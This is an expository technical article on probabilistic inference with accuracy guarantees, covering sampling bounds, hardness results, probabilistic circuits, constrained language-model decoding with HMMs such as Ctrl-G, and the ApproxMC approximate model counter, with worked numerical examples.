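# Probabilistic inference with accuracy guarantees, and what it can say about learned models

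## What probabilistic inference computes and what can be guaranteed about it

Probabilistic inference calculates how likely something is, given a model and some evidence. The model assigns a probability to every combination of the things it covers, such as diseases and symptoms, and the evidence is whatever we have observed about them. The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over the unknowns given the evidence. Medical diagnosis, machine translation, bioinformatics and ecology all use probabilistic inference.

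The formula fits on one line. The trouble is the number of terms in it, which usually puts an exact answer out of reach, and most of the fast substitutes come with no statement of how wrong they may be. Stefano Ermon, in *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees*, a set of slides, contrasted this with software for ordinary logic, whose builders treat soundness as crucial. In probabilistic reasoning, he observed, the emphasis has fallen on scale. Nobody minds an answer of 0.546780 where the truth is 0.546781, but 0.01 in place of 0.96 is another matter. (The phrase "provable inference" also names a different subject, cryptographic proofs that one specific language model produced one specific reply, as in the prototype that Help Net Security described in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).)

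### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of people have some condition, that a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it (the test's sensitivity), and that it also comes out positive for 5% of those who do not. These three numbers are the whole model. A patient tests positive, and that is the evidence. It can come about in two ways. Either the patient has the condition and the test caught it, with probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, or the patient is healthy and the test misfired, with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. The sum, 0.0585, is the evidence probability, the total probability that the model gives to the observation. It also goes by the name of normalizing constant, because dividing by it turns the joint probabilities into a posterior that adds up to 1:

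P(condition | positive) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154

So the patient has the condition with a probability of about 15%. Bayes' rule stays the same as models grow, but the sum in its denominator gets longer. Here it has two terms. With thirty possible diseases, each present or absent, it has 2³⁰ terms, about a billion, and with 1,000 yes-or-no variables it can have roughly 10³⁰⁰. The probability of any single complete combination is easy to compute, since it is a product of a few numbers, but a large model has too many combinations to add up one by one.

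Suppose the sum is too long to carry out, but someone has proved that the evidence probability lies between 0.05 and 0.07. The patient's posterior probability then lies between 0.009 / 0.07 ≈ 0.129 and 0.009 / 0.05 = 0.18, or about 13% and 18%. These limits form a sound bound, meaning that the true value is proved to lie between them, with no chance of error if the assumptions hold. They are tight enough for a doctor who orders a second test whenever the probability exceeds 10%, but a doctor whose threshold is 15% needs tighter ones. If the numerator is also known only within limits, the posterior's lower limit is the numerator's lower limit divided by the upper limit of the evidence probability, and its upper limit is the numerator's upper limit divided by the lower limit of the evidence probability.

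### Kinds of guarantee

Exact methods return 0.154, up to rounding. Methods that give sound lower and upper bounds rank below them. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) reserves the word "guaranteed" for deterministic results of this sort. Some of these methods are what David Poole and Alan Mackworth call "anytime" algorithms in their artificial intelligence textbook (section 9.4, *Probabilistic Inference*). They can be stopped at any time, and the bounds get closer together the longer they run.

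A weaker guarantee, called an (ε, δ) guarantee, allows a small chance of failure. It means that a randomized answer is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a program would return a value between 0.144 and 0.164 for the patient with probability at least 95%. The output doesn't show whether a run has failed, but repeating the program and taking the median makes failure less likely with little extra computation.

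An asymptotic guarantee is weaker still. It is a proof that the answer becomes correct as computation grows without limit, but it states no error for a finite run, and every actual run is finite. The standard example is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move through the possible combinations in random steps and record how often they visit each one. These methods scale better than exact ones, but Zaiser and colleagues note that they typically offer no strong guarantee on the error after a finite amount of time.

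An average-case guarantee is a proved bound on the error averaged over a random choice of problems, so it may fail for a particular problem. It is of interest for neural networks, where it can apply to a mechanistic estimate of a network's average behavior. Such an estimate is computed from the network's weights, without running the network on sampled inputs.

Other methods have no accuracy guarantee. Variational inference looks for the member of a simple family of distributions that is closest to the posterior, but Ermon points out that even the closest member may be arbitrarily far from it. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, note that Markov chain methods also lose their guarantees when users stop the runs well before the point that theory requires. They grant that such methods often work well, but call inference without error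 bounds inappropriate for decisions such as whether to begin a high-risk therapy. Amortized inference also lacks a guarantee. It trains a neural network once to output an approximate posterior for any new evidence in one pass. The output is only as good as the training, unless a further step corrects it, such as importance weighting, which reweights the network's samples by the model's own probabilities.

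### Measures of error

The meaning of ε depends on how error is measured. Absolute error is the difference between the estimate and the truth, and relative error is that difference divided by the truth. For whole distributions, the usual measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. If a program returns 10% for the patient above, its absolute error is 0.054 and its relative error is 35%. Since there are only two outcomes, the total variation distance is also 0.054.

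The choice between absolute and relative error hardly matters for probabilities near one half, but for rare events it determines whether the guarantee is useful. Suppose one machine fails once in a million uses, another fails once in a thousand, and a method outputs 0 for every input. Its absolute error is at most 0.001 for these machines, well within a guarantee of ε = 0.01. Yet over ten million uses the first machine fails about ten times and the second about ten thousand times, and the method gives the same answer for both. Its relative error is 100% in each case, which correctly reflects that its output contains no information about the machines.

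An error in the evidence probability can make a posterior inaccurate in the same way. An absolute error of 0.01 does limited harm when the evidence probability is 0.0585, since the patient's posterior stays between 13% and 19%. But if the evidence is a long list of readings with a total probability of one in a million, the same error leaves the posterior anywhere from 0 to 1. Relative errors carry over to the posterior much better. Kwisthout notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that if the numerator and the denominator are each correct to within a factor of 1 + ε, their ratio is correct to within a factor of (1 + ε)², which is 1.21 when 1 + ε is 1.1.

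### What sampling costs

The simplest method with a guarantee for a finite run is forward sampling: run the model many times, drawing each variable at random according to its probabilities, and count how often the event occurs. If p is the true probability and s the share of n independent draws in which the event occurred, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|s − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). An error of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires 18,445 draws, according to the table in Poole and Mackworth (2023), *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 9.8*. An error of 0.1 requires only 185, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many draws. Raising the confidence has a smaller effect. Going from 95% to 99% at an error of 0.1 increases the number from 185 to 265. The number of draws doesn't depend on the size of the model,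 so a model of a million variables needs the same 18,445 as the two-variable medical test, although each draw takes longer.

That is a remarkably good guarantee, but it bounds the absolute error. To estimate a probability of one in a million with an error no larger than the probability itself, the formula requires 1.8 trillion draws. This is more than necessary because Hoeffding's inequality ignores how small p is. The standard deviation of s is √(p(1 − p)/n), and reducing it to a tenth of p takes about 100/p draws, or a hundred million in this case. One also has to know p to know when to stop. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, pointed out that the required number of samples is finite only if p is not zero, and that deciding whether p is zero is NP-hard, a term that the next part explains.

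Tests of reliable systems often produce no failures. If the failure probability is p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So after n trials without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. For a million such trials, this bound is 0.000003, while Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.0014. Showing that the failure probability is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

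Rejection sampling extends this method to handle evidence. It draws from the model as before, discards every draw that disagrees with the evidence, and estimates the probability from the rest. If the evidence has probability p, getting one surviving draw takes 1/p draws on average. For the positive test that is about 17, so 18,445 surviving draws take about 315,000 draws in total, which a laptop manages easily. *8.6 Stochastic Simulation*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives an example with less probable evidence, a fire-alarm model in which someone sees smoke but hears no report of people leaving. The evidence has probability 0.0128, so 1,000 draws leave about 13. With 13 draws, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error below 0.25 with only about 61% confidence.

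This problem also arises with ordinary observations, because when an observation is detailed, every possible value of it is unlikely. Thirty yes-or-no readings have about a billion combinations, and if the probability spreads evenly over them, each survivor takes about a billion draws on average, whichever combination is observed. And in diagnosis, people mostly ask because something unusual has happened.

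### What the hardness theorems rule out

Three results from the 1990s leave little room for a general algorithm that avoids these difficulties. They concern Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram without cycles, in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend directly on it, together with a table for each variable. The table gives the variable's probabilities for each setting of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The medical test is a network with two variables and one arrow.

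Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has any satisfying assignment (SAT). The lecture slides *Stochastic inference in BNs* draw the construction for a small formula. Each logical variable becomes a fair coin flip. Each clause gets a node that is true exactly when the clause is, and a final node is true exactly when all the clauses are. For the formula (A or B or C) and (C or D or not A) and (B or C or not D), 11 of the 16 settings satisfy every clause, so the final node is true with probability 11/16. For a formula with n variables, this probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so computing it exactly also gives the number of solutions. Exact inference is therefore #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula, a problem with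 no known efficient general algorithm.

The same construction shows that approximating a probability with bounded relative error is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution, because an estimate within any finite factor of the true probability is zero exactly when that probability is zero. Kwisthout derives this as a corollary of Cooper's result. The only guarantee left is a fixed absolute error on an unconditional probability, which forward sampling provides.

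Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, when conditioning on evidence, it is NP-hard to guarantee an absolute error below 1/2, which is the error bound we get by always answering 0.5. One way to show this is to take the network for a formula, condition on its last node being true, and ask for the probability that A is true, with some error below 1/2. If the answer is 0.5 or more, the true value is above zero, so a satisfiable formula has a solution with A true. If the answer is less than 0.5, the true value is below 1, so a satisfiable formula has a solution with A false. We fix A to that value and repeat with B and the remaining variables until we have a complete assignment, then check whether it satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, the formula is unsatisfiable. An efficient randomized algorithm for this problem would give every problem in NP an efficient randomized algorithm,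 which complexity theorists do not expect, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. According to Kwisthout, the proof needs only one evidence variable and at most three arrows into any node, so the problem remains hard even when the network is sparse.

The third result comes from Roth's *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993; journal version 1996), which proves that counting a formula's solutions is intractable even when finding one is trivial. For example, a monotone formula contains no negations, so setting every variable to true always satisfies it, but counting its solutions is still hard. For most of the restricted classes that Roth studied, approximating the count is also hard. The journal version covers even very loose approximations, showing that for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to come within a factor of 2^(n^(1−ε)) of the count for n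 variables.

Some approximations become feasible, however, if the algorithm can call a SAT solver. Chakraborty and colleagues allow this because SAT solvers now handle very large formulas. The number of calls needed to estimate the count within a relative error ε, with confidence 1 − δ, grows only with 1/ε², log(1/δ) and the logarithm of the number of variables. But for a formula with n variables, allowing an additive error of even 2^(n/2−2) solutions leaves counting as hard as before. This is consistent with what forward sampling achieves, because the allowed error is a tiny share of all assignments. For 100 variables, it is about 3 × 10¹⁴ solutions, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of all assignments, and forward sampling is impractical at that precision.

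They also looked at thresholds, which is how probabilities usually enter a decision. Deciding with high confidence whether a count is above or below a sharp threshold is essentially as hard as counting, because a binary search over thresholds recovers the count. If one leaves a gap of more than a factor of four between "high" and "low" and accepts any answer inside the gap, a SAT solver again suffices. So a safety rule such as "stop if the risk exceeds one in a million" is much harder to apply exactly than with some slack.

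Exact inference takes time proportional to the number of variables (for tables of bounded size) in networks where at most one path joins any two nodes, and it stays efficient if the network is sufficiently tree-like. Rejection sampling is efficient when the evidence is likely. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives a randomized algorithm that achieves any fixed relative error in polynomial time if there are few evidence variables and the probabilities in each table don't vary too much. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability in that variable's table, and the largest ratio between the two anywhere in the network must be bounded. This ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 in the medical test and infinite in the network for a formula, whose tables hold zeros and ones. Both conditions matter, because the problem is NP-hard again with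 a bounded ratio and unlimited evidence. Huggins concludes that near-determinism makes inference hard, which seems right about the tables but does not account for the evidence.

These theorems are about the worst case, so a faster algorithm for some special class does not affect them. If P = NP were proved, they would no longer rule out efficient algorithms. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate* (2026) gives a faster algorithm for a special class. Its (ε, δ) method counts the solutions of formulas in disjunctive normal form, where satisfying any one of a list of alternatives is enough, and it scales to millions of variables. Efficient approximation was already possible for these formulas with the sampling algorithm that Karp, Luby and Madras published in 1989. The method does not carry its relative guarantee over to the hard formulas, even though the negation of a formula made of clauses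 has exactly this form and the two counts add up to 2ⁿ. Suppose that a formula with 20 variables has 10 solutions. Its negation has 1,048,566, and an estimate of that number with an error of 1% may be off by more than 10,000, so subtracting the estimate from 2²⁰ does not give the original count to within 1%.

### Errors in the inference and errors in the model

All the guarantees above concern the distance between a computed answer and the answer the model implies. Zaiser and colleagues recount a case in which that distance was large enough that a histogram from a sampler in the programming tool Pyro fell outside the guaranteed bounds of an earlier method. The cause was an undocumented assumption that every run of the program draws the same number of random values, which a program with a random loop violates. Sound bounds are good at catching errors like this, which lie in the computation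 rather than the model.

A probabilistic model is misspecified when it does not match the world, so that even exact inference misleads. Suppose the patient comes to a specialist clinic where 10% of visitors have the condition, but the doctor still uses the model with 1%. Exact inference in that model gives 15%, while the correct figure for this clinic is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%. Tightening the bound on the model's 15% does not correct this error. The same limitation applies to proposals to base decisions about the safety of AI systems on computed probabilities, and to the 3/n rule, which holds only for the conditions of the trials.

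The evidence probability can at least help detect a mismatch between the model and the clinic. Under the doctor's model, 5.85% of tests come out positive, whereas the clinic's own records would show about 13.5%. Further computation on the model could not reveal this difference without data from the clinic.

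## Probabilistic circuits: learned models built for exact inference

The hardness theorems apply to inference in arbitrary models. Anyone free to choose the model can avoid them by allowing only models in which the long sum takes little computation. Such a model may fit the world less well, so error in the model replaces some of the error in the inference.

Variable elimination, a classic exact method, computes the sum by removing one variable at a time. It multiplies the tables that contain the variable, adds up over the variable's values, and stores the result as a new table over the other variables in those tables. In a chain of 1,000 yes-or-no variables, each depending only on the one before, no table covers more than two variables, and a few thousand small operations replace a sum of about 10³⁰⁰ terms. The new tables grow larger in models with more interconnected variables. The treewidth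 of a model is the number of variables in the largest new table under the best order of removal. It is 1 for the chain and 30 for a square grid of 30 by 30 variables linked to their neighbors. With treewidth w and yes-or-no variables, the largest multiplication covers w + 1 variables and produces 2^(w+1) entries, which is four for the chain and about two billion for the grid. The junction tree algorithm arranges the same tables in a tree and passes results along it in both directions. This gives the probabilities of all variables at once, but the computation required is still exponential in treewidth.

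Low treewidth is sufficient for efficient inference but not necessary. For example, in the uniform distribution over n-bit strings with an even number of ones, each bit depends on all the others together, so a model over the bits alone has treewidth n − 1. But a program that reads the string from left to right only has to track whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. Probabilistic circuits can exploit this kind of structure.

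### How a circuit computes a marginal

A probabilistic circuit is a calculation made of additions and multiplications that takes a value for every variable and outputs the probability of that combination. *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (2017) defines it with three rules. Any distribution over a single variable is a circuit, called a leaf. A weighted sum of circuits is a circuit if no weight is negative and the circuits all cover the same variables, a condition called smoothness. A product of circuits is a circuit if no two of them share a variable, a condition called decomposability. The weights of a sum normally add to 1, so that the whole circuit is a probability distribution.

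According to *A Compositional Theory of Curvature in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026), the term "probabilistic circuit" covers several older formats, including Adnan Darwiche's arithmetic circuits and Poon and Domingos's sum-product networks. In *Sum-Product Networks* (2012), Poon and Domingos observed that their networks can represent any junction tree of low treewidth just as compactly, and that for some distributions the networks are exponentially smaller than junction trees.

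Write [A 0.9] for a leaf that outputs 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false. A small circuit over two variables is then

0.3 · [A 0.9][B 0.2] + 0.7 · [A 0.1][B 0.6]

With A and B both true, it outputs 0.3 · 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.054 + 0.042 = 0.096. To find the probability of A alone, we replace each leaf for B by its total over both values of B, which is 1, and evaluate the circuit again:

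P(A) = 0.3 · 0.9 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.1 · 1 = 0.34

So P(B given A) = 0.096 / 0.34 ≈ 0.28. Without knowing A, the probability of B is 0.3 · 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.48. A and B are independent within each product, but the sum makes them dependent. If A is true, the first product is more likely to be the source, and B has a probability of only 0.2 in that product.

Replacing leaves by their totals gives the correct total in any circuit that obeys the two rules. The total of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the totals. The total of a product whose factors share no variable is the product of the totals, for the same reason that expanding (a + b)(c + d) gives every pairing exactly once. The circuit's total can therefore be computed from sums at the leaves, each over a single variable. This fails if either rule is broken. The product [A 0.9][A 0.1] adds up to 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18 over the two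 values of A, but multiplying the leaves' totals gives 1. The sum 0.5 · [A 0.9] + 0.5 · [A 0.9][B 0.2] adds up to 1.5 over all values of A and B, because the first term counts once for each value of B, but replacing the leaves by their totals again gives 1. Martens and Medabalimi (2014), in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, proved that the two rules are necessary and sufficient for a slightly strengthened form of this property.

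One pass uses each connection in the circuit once, so the time is linear in the circuit's size. A conditional probability takes two passes. Unlike in rejection sampling, evidence with a probability of one in a billion takes no longer to handle than evidence with a probability of one half. The method covers events that restrict each variable separately, such as "A is true and C is 3 or 4." An event that relates variables to each other, such as "exactly one of these is true," generally takes more work, as does finding the most probable combination of values. For the latter, Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, cite a further condition called determinism, which allows at most one term of each sum to be nonzero for any given input.

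### How far learned circuits have scaled

Training adjusts the weights and leaves to make the data as probable as possible. The usual circuit for text is a hidden Markov model (HMM), whose hidden state changes at random from one position to the next. Each token (a word or piece of a word) depends only on the current state. *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) introduced PyJuice, a system for training and running large circuits. The next obstacle to scaling was the size of the transition table, which has h² entries for h hidden states.

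Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, replaced this table with a product of two sparse ones, which reduces the work per token from h² operations to about 2h^(3/2). That let them go from 2¹⁵ hidden states to 2¹⁹, or 524,288. At that size a full table would take 275 billion operations per token, and theirs takes about 760 million. They compared their circuits with earlier ones and with diffusion models, neural networks that generate data by gradually removing noise. Lower is better throughout:

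| Data set | Measure | Earlier circuit | Monarch circuit | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 (characters) | bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | ≤ 1.47 |
| LM1B (news text) | perplexity | 320.8 | 190.3 | ≤ 40.2 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | bits per dimension | 5.08 | 4.62 | 3.72 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | bits per dimension | 5.05 | 4.33 | 3.40 |

A perplexity of 190 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, that of an even choice among 190 tokens. On images, the gap of 0.9 bits per dimension comes to about 2,765 bits per image, because a 32 × 32 color image has 3,072 dimensions. The diffusion models' text scores carry a "≤" because those models can only bound the probability they give to a text, whereas a circuit computes it exactly.

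More states alone will probably not close the gap. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) trained circuits with 16 to 2,048 hidden states per hidden variable on 16 × 16 crops of ImageNet pictures and measured how much information one part of the picture carried about the rest. Each doubling of the states makes room for one more bit of this information, but the trained circuits gained only 0.23 bits per doubling on average. With 2,048 states they captured 3.62 bits. The limit was 11, and Shao and Liu estimated that the data contained at least 8.37, so training left some of the circuits' capacity unused. Part of the difficulty is that hidden states must differ from one another to be useful. They also proved that states which start out identical stay identical under the standard training methods.

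Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, investigated why circuits lag behind transformers, the networks behind today's language models. One reason is how circuits predict the next token. An HMM with k states does so by averaging k fixed distributions. The average can exceed 50% for a token only if one of the k distributions does, and each distribution can exceed 50% for only one token. An HMM therefore needs at least one state per token, or 50,257 for GPT-2's vocabulary, to be able to predict each token with more than 50% confidence. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the averaging with a transformer's output layer, the modified HMM roughly matched a small transformer on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, although a gap remained on a larger collection. But the new output layer is neither a weighted sum nor a product, so the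 one-pass argument does not apply to the modified model.

The other reason is that most large circuits split their variables into groups in a fixed pattern, while in a transformer, which words are related to which depends on the text. On synthetic data whose dependencies matched the circuit's pattern, the circuit's average loss was 3.16, close to the transformer's 3.02. On data with a different pattern, the circuit's loss was 6.30. Circuits that mix several patterns are provably more expressive and still allow exact inference, but Zhao and colleagues found almost no benefit from mixing patterns on the Penn Treebank. They consider how to train these circuits well an open problem.

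### Distributions that need enormous circuits

Better training cannot remove every limit of probabilistic circuits. A large enough circuit can represent any distribution over finitely many yes-or-no variables, if only by listing all combinations, so the theory is about how large the circuit must be. De Colnet and Mengel (2021), in *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits*, compare classes of circuits by the size of the smallest circuit in each class that can represent the same function.

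Martens and Medabalimi showed that a distribution can have marginals that are quick to compute and still need an exponentially large circuit, even to approximate it. Their example is the uniform distribution over the spanning trees of m points, where any two points may be linked and a spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the points without forming a loop. Probabilities for these trees can be calculated quickly from determinants, but determinants involve subtraction, and a circuit with non-negative weights can only add and multiply. The proof breaks a circuit into a sum of products, each of which divides the links into two sizable groups and treats the groups independently. Many triangles then have links in both groups. To rule out loops, the product has to forbid certain links or combinations of links, which excludes most of the spanning trees. Each product can cover at most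 a fraction 2^(−m/15120) of the trees, so the number of products has to grow exponentially with m. The constant 1/15120 is so small that the bound is very weak for graphs with a few thousand points.

Leland and Choi proved that it is NP-hard to approximate an arbitrary distribution within a total variation distance of less than 1/4 using any kind of model, circuit or not, whose marginals can be computed efficiently. Given a logical formula f, add a variable Y and consider the truth assignments in which either Y is true and f holds, or Y is false and all the other variables are true. Let P be the uniform distribution over these assignments. If f has no solution, only one assignment qualifies and P(Y) = 0. If f has k solutions, then P(Y) = k/(k + 1), which is at least 1/2. A model within 1/4 of P would give Y a probability below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second, so we could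 compute that marginal to determine whether f has a solution.

They also showed that however small the total variation distance, the ratio between the true and approximate probabilities of a particular event can be arbitrarily large, so even a successful approximation may not be good enough. This is the same problem that absolute errors pose for rare events, extended to a whole distribution. It matters whenever a circuit is used in place of another model.

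### Steering a language model with a circuit

A language model computes the probability of the next token given the text so far. The probability that the finished text will meet some condition is a sum over all possible continuations, which is far too long to carry out. Ctrl-G, a system that Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) presented in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, carries out the sum in a different model. It trains an HMM on text sampled from the language model, a step known as distillation. The user then expresses the condition as a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads tokens one by one, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the text at the end. For the condition that the phrase "gets cold" must appear, three states are enough: no match yet, "gets" just read, and phrase found. Ctrl-G chooses each token with a probability proportional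 to

(language model's probability of the token) × (HMM's probability that the text will meet the condition if this token comes next)

The second factor concerns an event that depends on many tokens jointly, so totals at the leaves are not enough. The HMM and the automaton both run from left to right, so they can be combined into a larger circuit whose states pair one state from each. Working backward from the last token then gives the exact probability of the event for every pair. For n tokens, h hidden states and an automaton with m transitions, the time grows as nmh².

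Zhang, Kung and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter language model with an HMM of about 2 billion parameters. They had the combined system continue stories or fill gaps in them while meeting requirements for phrases and word counts. Every output met the requirements. GPT-4 met them in 57% of the continuations and 36% of the insertions, though human raters preferred its prose in the continuations. Much newer models still fail at such tasks. In tests by Sun and Meel (2026), reported in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, GPT-5.6 Luna satisfied 306 of 500 conditions, which were more intricate than those in the earlier study.

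The 100% is guaranteed even if the HMM imitates the language model badly, as long as the HMM gives every token a nonzero probability. If no continuation can meet the condition after a given token, the second factor is zero and Ctrl-G never picks that token.

The HMM's quality does affect which permitted texts Ctrl-G produces. Suppose the language model gives two next words equal probability, and its continuations would meet the condition 80% of the time after the first word and 20% after the second. Among its texts that meet the condition, the first word then appears 80% of the time. If the HMM estimates these chances as 10% and 40%, Ctrl-G picks the first word only 20% of the time. All the outputs still meet the condition, so reading them does not reveal the error.

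Sun and Meel say that their guarantees do not bound the difference between the HMM and the language model. Their system, NFA-LM, addresses a different weakness of Ctrl-G. Ctrl-G uses a type of automaton that must be exponentially large for some conditions with short descriptions, and it finished fewer than half of their 500 conditions within 256 seconds. NFA-LM uses a more compact type of automaton and estimates the HMM's probabilities by sampling, with an (ε, δ) guarantee on the relative error. It finished all 500, averaging about 28 seconds each.

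They also proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distribution of a text of n tokens is within total variation distance nε of the one that exact HMM probabilities would give. In their experiments ε was 0.1 and texts ran to 64 tokens, so the bound can reach 6.4, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take an ε 64 times smaller and about 4,000 times the computation, since the running time grows with 1/ε². The errors they measured were much smaller than the guarantee, at most 0.3% in the 232 cases where they could compute the exact answer.

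Pinsker's inequality, which Leland and Choi cite, could also bound the distance between the HMM and the language model, but a useful guarantee by this route is a long way off. The inequality bounds total variation using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which distillation minimizes. This divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the language model's text using the HMM's probabilities. To guarantee a total variation below 0.1, it has to be below about 0.03 bits for the entire text. For comparison, the gap between the Monarch circuit and the diffusion model on LM1B is about 2.2 bits per token.

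Experiments also show the effect of the mismatch. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) describes training a new HMM for mathematical reasoning because such text differs so much from ordinary prose. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), Dang, Song and colleagues had a language model write database queries. When an HMM guided a single attempt, 56.2% of the queries were correct, compared with 59.8% when they only blocked tokens that would break the syntax.

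To fix this, they treated the HMM's guidance as a proposal and corrected it with the language model's own probabilities. The method, sequential Monte Carlo, writes several texts in parallel, weights each by how far the guidance has departed from the language model, and repeatedly copies texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. With eight texts, accuracy rose to 69.1%, compared with 67.2% for blocking with the same correction. As the number of texts grows, the results converge to the language model's true distribution given the condition. This guarantee applies to the language model itself, but it is asymptotic, so it does not bound the error for any finite number of texts. In a separate test on function calls, the HMM computations made generation three to ten times slower.

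The same HMM could also estimate how often a language model would produce a forbidden phrase without steering. The result would be exact for the HMM but not for the language model. If the phrase is rare, Leland and Choi's result on ratios means the estimate could be wrong by any factor, even if the two models were very close in total variation.

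## ApproxMC: counting solutions to within a stated factor

ApproxMC gives approximate answers for arbitrary logical formulas, whereas probabilistic circuits give exact answers but only for models built in a restricted form. Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi introduced ApproxMC in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013). The program estimates how many solutions a formula has, to within a factor the user chooses. That factor is the same whether the solutions make up half of all assignments or one in a trillion. ApproxMC needs a SAT solver, which may take exponentially long on a hard formula.

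### From probabilities to counts

To turn inference into counting, we write the model as a formula and give each variable two weights, one for true and one for false. The weight of a solution is the product of the weights of its values, and the weighted model count is the sum of these products over all solutions. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023* (Fichte and Hecher, 2025) says this sum is also called "probability of evidence."

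The medical test has two variables, the condition C (with weights 0.01 and 0.99) and the test result. Two helper variables describe how the test behaves. H, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, is true if the test would detect the condition, and F, with weights 0.05 and 0.95, is true if it would misfire on a healthy patient. The test comes out positive exactly when this formula is true:

(C and H) or (not C and F)

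When C is true, H must be true and F can take either value, so the weights of these solutions add up to 0.01 · 0.9 · (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.009. When C is false, F must be true and H can take either value, so the weights add up to 0.99 · 0.05 · (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.0495. The weighted count is their sum, 0.0585, the same evidence probability as before. The same translation works for any Bayesian network whose variables have finitely many values.

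ApproxMC's basic algorithm counts solutions without weights, so fair coins must replace the weights. Ten coins encode a number from 0 to 1,023, which is below 10 with probability 10/1,024, or about 0.0098, so "this number is below 10" can stand for C. H and F are encoded the same way, with probabilities 922/1,024 and 51/1,024. The formula then has 30 coins, and 62,396,416 of their 2³⁰ combinations are solutions, a share of 0.0581. Using more coins per weight brings the share closer to 0.0585.

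### How the program counts

A SAT solver can list solutions one at a time if, after each solution, we add a clause that excludes it. This is too slow for 62 million solutions, let alone 2¹⁰⁰. ApproxMC lists only a small random portion of the solutions and scales up that count to estimate the total.

ApproxMC selects a portion of the solutions with random parity constraints, also called XOR constraints. For each constraint, the program includes each variable with probability 1/2, then flips a coin to decide whether the number of true variables among those included must be odd or even. Each constraint keeps half of the solutions on average. With m constraints, the solutions fall into 2^m cells, one for each pattern of odd and even, and the coin flips pick one. The program looks for the smallest m at which the chosen cell holds fewer solutions than a fixed threshold. It then counts the solutions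 in that cell and multiplies by 2^m to estimate the total.

In the medical example, twenty constraints leave 59.5 solutions on average. If a run finds 61, its estimate is 61 · 2²⁰, about 64 million, and the estimated probability is 61/1,024 ≈ 0.0596. The program repeats this several times with new constraints and returns the median estimate. If the original formula has fewer solutions than the threshold, the solver lists them all and the count is exact.

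The threshold depends only on the tolerance ε:

threshold = 9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)²

For ε = 0.8, the usual setting, this is 9.84 · 1.444 · 5.0625 ≈ 72. For ε = 0.1 it is about 1,300, and for ε = 0.05 about 4,550. If S is the true count and c the output, the guarantee is

P( S/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)S ) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the output is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. The probability is over the program's own random choices, so the guarantee holds for every formula, not just an average one. In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) give an example where the program returned 184 for a formula with 180 solutions. Any output from 100 to 324 would have been within the factor of 1.8.

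A factor of 1.8 is too loose for many posteriors. A posterior is the ratio of two counts, so its error factor can reach 1.8² = 3.24, and the patient's 15% could come out anywhere between about 5% and 49%. With ε = 0.05, the ratio is accurate to within about 10%, but the solver has to list thousands of solutions in every run.

### Pairwise independence and the median

Fixing a few variables at random could split the solutions into very uneven cells. For example, if A is true in every solution, the cell where A is false is empty. Random parities avoid this because, for any two assignments, the cell one falls in is independent of the cell the other falls in.

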